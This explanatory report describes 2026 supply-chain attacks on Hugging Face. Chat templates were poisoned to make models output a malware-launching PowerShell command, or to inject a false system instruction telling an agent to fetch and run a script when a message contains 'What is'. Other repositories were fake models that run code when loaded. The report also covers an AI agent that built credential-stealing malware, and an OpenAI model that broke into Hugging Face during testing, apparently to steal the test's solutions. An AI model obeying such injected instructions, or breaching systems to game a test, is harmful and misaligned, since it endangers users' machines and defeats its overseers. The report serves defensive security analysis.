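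On 26 November 2026, a security researcher who writes as Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for a project called Malspark. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious models from two accounts, which had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day. All five were GGUF files, the usual format for running a language model on one's own computer. According to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), the scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories, so about one in 45,000 of them was malicious.

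An account called Mir2k published two of the models, advertising them as "uncensored". A GGUF file begins with a header that gives the location of each block of weights, and the software that runs the model ignores everything else. The attacker added a Windows program after the last block, where it had no effect on the model. The attacker also added a hidden instruction to the chat template that told the model to begin every answer with a certain command. If the user ran that command in PowerShell, a Windows command-line tool, it extracted the program from the model file and started it. The program could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency.

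The attack infected a computer only if the user ran an unexplained command that appeared at the top of every answer, not when the user loaded one of these files. The command should have made many people suspicious.

The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model with no program inside. Their template checked whether the user's latest message contained "What is". If so, it added a false system instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a script. Düzgün could not obtain the script, so its purpose is unknown. These three models contain a true backdoor in their template, triggered by "What is", whereas Mir2k's template had no trigger and acted on every message.

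The timdedid attack closely resembles the attacks that Fogel and colleagues tested on agents. Those attacks worked least often with a Qwen3 model, and the timdedid attack may have worked even less often, since the attacker's models had only 1.7 billion weights.

Düzgün notes that, despite the post's title, Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people. The two Mir2k models account for 1,946 of the downloads, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026). The attacker uploaded them on 22 and 24 November with harmless templates and added the malicious instruction only on 26 November. Anyone who downloaded them before then received the hidden program but not the instruction that led users to run it.

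The number of infected computers is unknown, as the German site KIberblick points out in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. A copy of one timdedid model, with 173 downloads, was still available that day from Ollama, another service that distributes models.

### What the scan could not see

ThreatRoundup reports that the scan read 572,184 chat templates as text, without running them. Düzgün's scanning tool can also find data hidden after the weights. Both checks take little compute because they don't require running the model. But an attacker can change a file after uploading it, so the result can depend on when the scan runs. For example, a scan of the templates on 25 November would have found nothing wrong with the Mir2k models.

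Neither check can reveal a backdoor in the weights, so the scan of 3.27 million repositories did not test the models for hidden behaviour. A model trained like the ones in *Sleeper Agents* would pass both checks if it had a normal template and no extra data in its file. Finding its backdoor would require running the model or analysing its weights, and the GGUF repositories alone hold 2.56 petabytes (2.56 million gigabytes) of weights, by Faisal's count.

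An anonymous audit called *Canary* found 24 malicious templates among 185,000 GGUF models, almost five times as many as Düzgün found in a larger set of models. Some of the 24 may have been tests, since Fogel and colleagues uploaded altered templates to the site. The two searches may also have defined "malicious" differently, so the higher count doesn't necessarily mean there were more attacks.

### Fake models that run code on loading

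Common model-loading software has a setting that allows it to run Python code supplied with a model. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, call this a critical security concern for model-sharing sites. An attacker can use the setting without building a model.

The most widely downloaded example imitated Qwen2, a family of language models from China. Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts, in a campaign that began in September 2026. Antipov (2026) summarises the company's findings for the Russian site SecurityLab in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*. The attackers targeted people who run models on servers with powerful graphics chips. If a user allowed the code to run, it installed a program that mined cryptocurrency for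 the attackers. Some versions also gave them remote access to the server.

One of these repositories had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, although it contained no neural network. The number of infected servers is unknown and could be much smaller than the download count. Pluto Security estimates that the attackers' main wallet received about $5,000, or roughly 16 cents for each of the campaign's 32,000 downloads. Hugging Face's scanners from Protect AI and JFrog looked for known malware and dangerous file formats and missed the harmful Python code. Hugging Face removed the first group of accounts after complaints, but the attackers returned within days with 19 more repositories.

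ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes another case, which JFrog's researchers found on 24 November. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had built, uploaded and tested the malware. The person directing the agent is unknown.

The agent first published a fake Llama model. Its loading code collected passwords and access keys from the machine it ran on and sent them to a repository that the attacker controlled. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent ran the code on its own machine, which published its own keys. The fake model also contained malicious pickle files and a template that tried to run code on the host, but current versions of the commonly used software block both by default.

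Five hours later, the same account published a second fake model under a new name. It contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning about it. The site disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that anyone else's data had been stolen. Only two were fake models carrying the credential stealer, and the agent used the others for tests or to store stolen data.

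Several other attackers hid malware in files that imitated models:

- Rapid7, a security company, found pickle files on Hugging Face that installed programs for controlling a computer remotely.
- JFrog's Or Peles found a cryptocurrency miner in a fake DeepSeek model, as he describes in *Malicious DeepSeek‑R2 PyTorch Model Discovered Hosting XMRig Miner*.
- *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes remote-access code in an older file format that scanners failed to read.
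- Rogue Authority's *Poems on Pastebin, miners on Ollama* (2026) analyses malware that serves fake models to exposed Ollama servers. The names of the files let them escape the model folder and plant a mining program elsewhere.

### Did the intruder in July 2026 alter any models?

An intruder with access to Hugging Face's own systems might be able to change models that people already trust, as well as upload fakes. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model broke into the site in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing the model.

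Hugging Face gave the first official answer on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reporting that it had found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with public models, datasets or hosted applications. It also said it had "verified clean" its container images and published software packages. That is a stronger claim than the one about models, because a company can find no evidence of tampering without having checked every file.

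Hugging Face published a fuller account on 27 July, in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Bruce Schneier quotes its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The company recovered records of about 17,600 actions the intruder took from 9 to 13 July. The only customer content the intruder accessed was five datasets, which appeared to contain material related to the test OpenAI was running. Hugging Face found no effect on customers' models and believes the intruder was trying to steal the test's solutions.

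An intruder with that motive had little reason to alter a model, which makes the finding more credible. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns that the intruder may have had permission to change a package even if "no unauthorized package shipped". A developer who recorded a model's hash before 9 July can check whether the model has changed without relying on Hugging Face's investigation.

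### What attackers have altered

The table sorts the known attacks by the part the attacker altered or used. It leaves out *Canary*'s 24 templates because some may have been tests.

| Part | Attacks in real use | Effect or apparent aim |
|---|---|---|
| Loading code or pickle files | 31 fake Qwen2 repositories; the AI agent's two fake models; the cases from Rapid7 and Peles; the fake Qwen2 file in an older format | Mining, theft of credentials, remote control |
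| Names of files sent to a server | Fake models for Ollama servers | Mining |
| Chat template | Mir2k's two models, which also contained a hidden program; timdedid's three models | Theft and remote control; running an unknown script |
| Weights | None | – |
| Graph | None | – |

None of these cases is a weight or graph backdoor in real use. Küchler and colleagues did not confirm one in their scan for leakage between users, nor did Palo Alto Networks in its warnings about graphs.

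MITRE's July 2026 grades fit this pattern, except that the November attacks now seem to justify the top grade, "realized", for altered templates.

### Why the last two rows are empty

Attackers may prefer malware because it is simpler and pays directly. A cryptocurrency miner starts earning as soon as a victim runs it, and the attacker does not need a working model. A weight backdoor usually pays only if someone deploys the model, the trigger reaches it, and the attacker can profit from the model's output. Graph backdoors also have fewer possible targets among people who run models at home, because a GGUF file doesn't store a graph, and the software that runs the model builds it.

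The fake Qwen2 campaign supports this explanation, at least for criminals who want quick money. It is much weaker evidence about spies or saboteurs, who might accept more work and a longer wait for a backdoor that stays hidden.

Weight and graph backdoors may also exist undetected. Hugging Face's scanners missed malicious, human-readable Python code, and Faisal reports that antivirus and pickle scanners also failed to flag the Mir2k files. According to KIberblick, Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files smaller than 2 gigabytes, which excludes many language models.

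Some commercial scanners look for suspicious graphs, but searching the whole site for weight backdoors would take a lot of computing time and labour. If testing one GGUF repository took an hour, a single machine would need almost 26 years to test all 226,310. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the search would also flag about 11,000 clean repositories, and someone would have to investigate each one.

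The known attacks were easier to discover than a weight backdoor would be, partly because the attackers made mistakes. Pluto Security found the first group of fake Qwen2 models through backup files that the attacker had left in a test account, and the AI agent published its own keys. Malware also leaves traces, such as heavy processor use or connections to unfamiliar servers, while a weight backdoor that only changes an answer leaves neither.

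The empty rows are therefore weak evidence that weight and graph backdoors are rare. If 100 public models each contained such a backdoor, and researchers had an independent 1 per cent chance of noticing each one, the chance that they had noticed none would be $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent.
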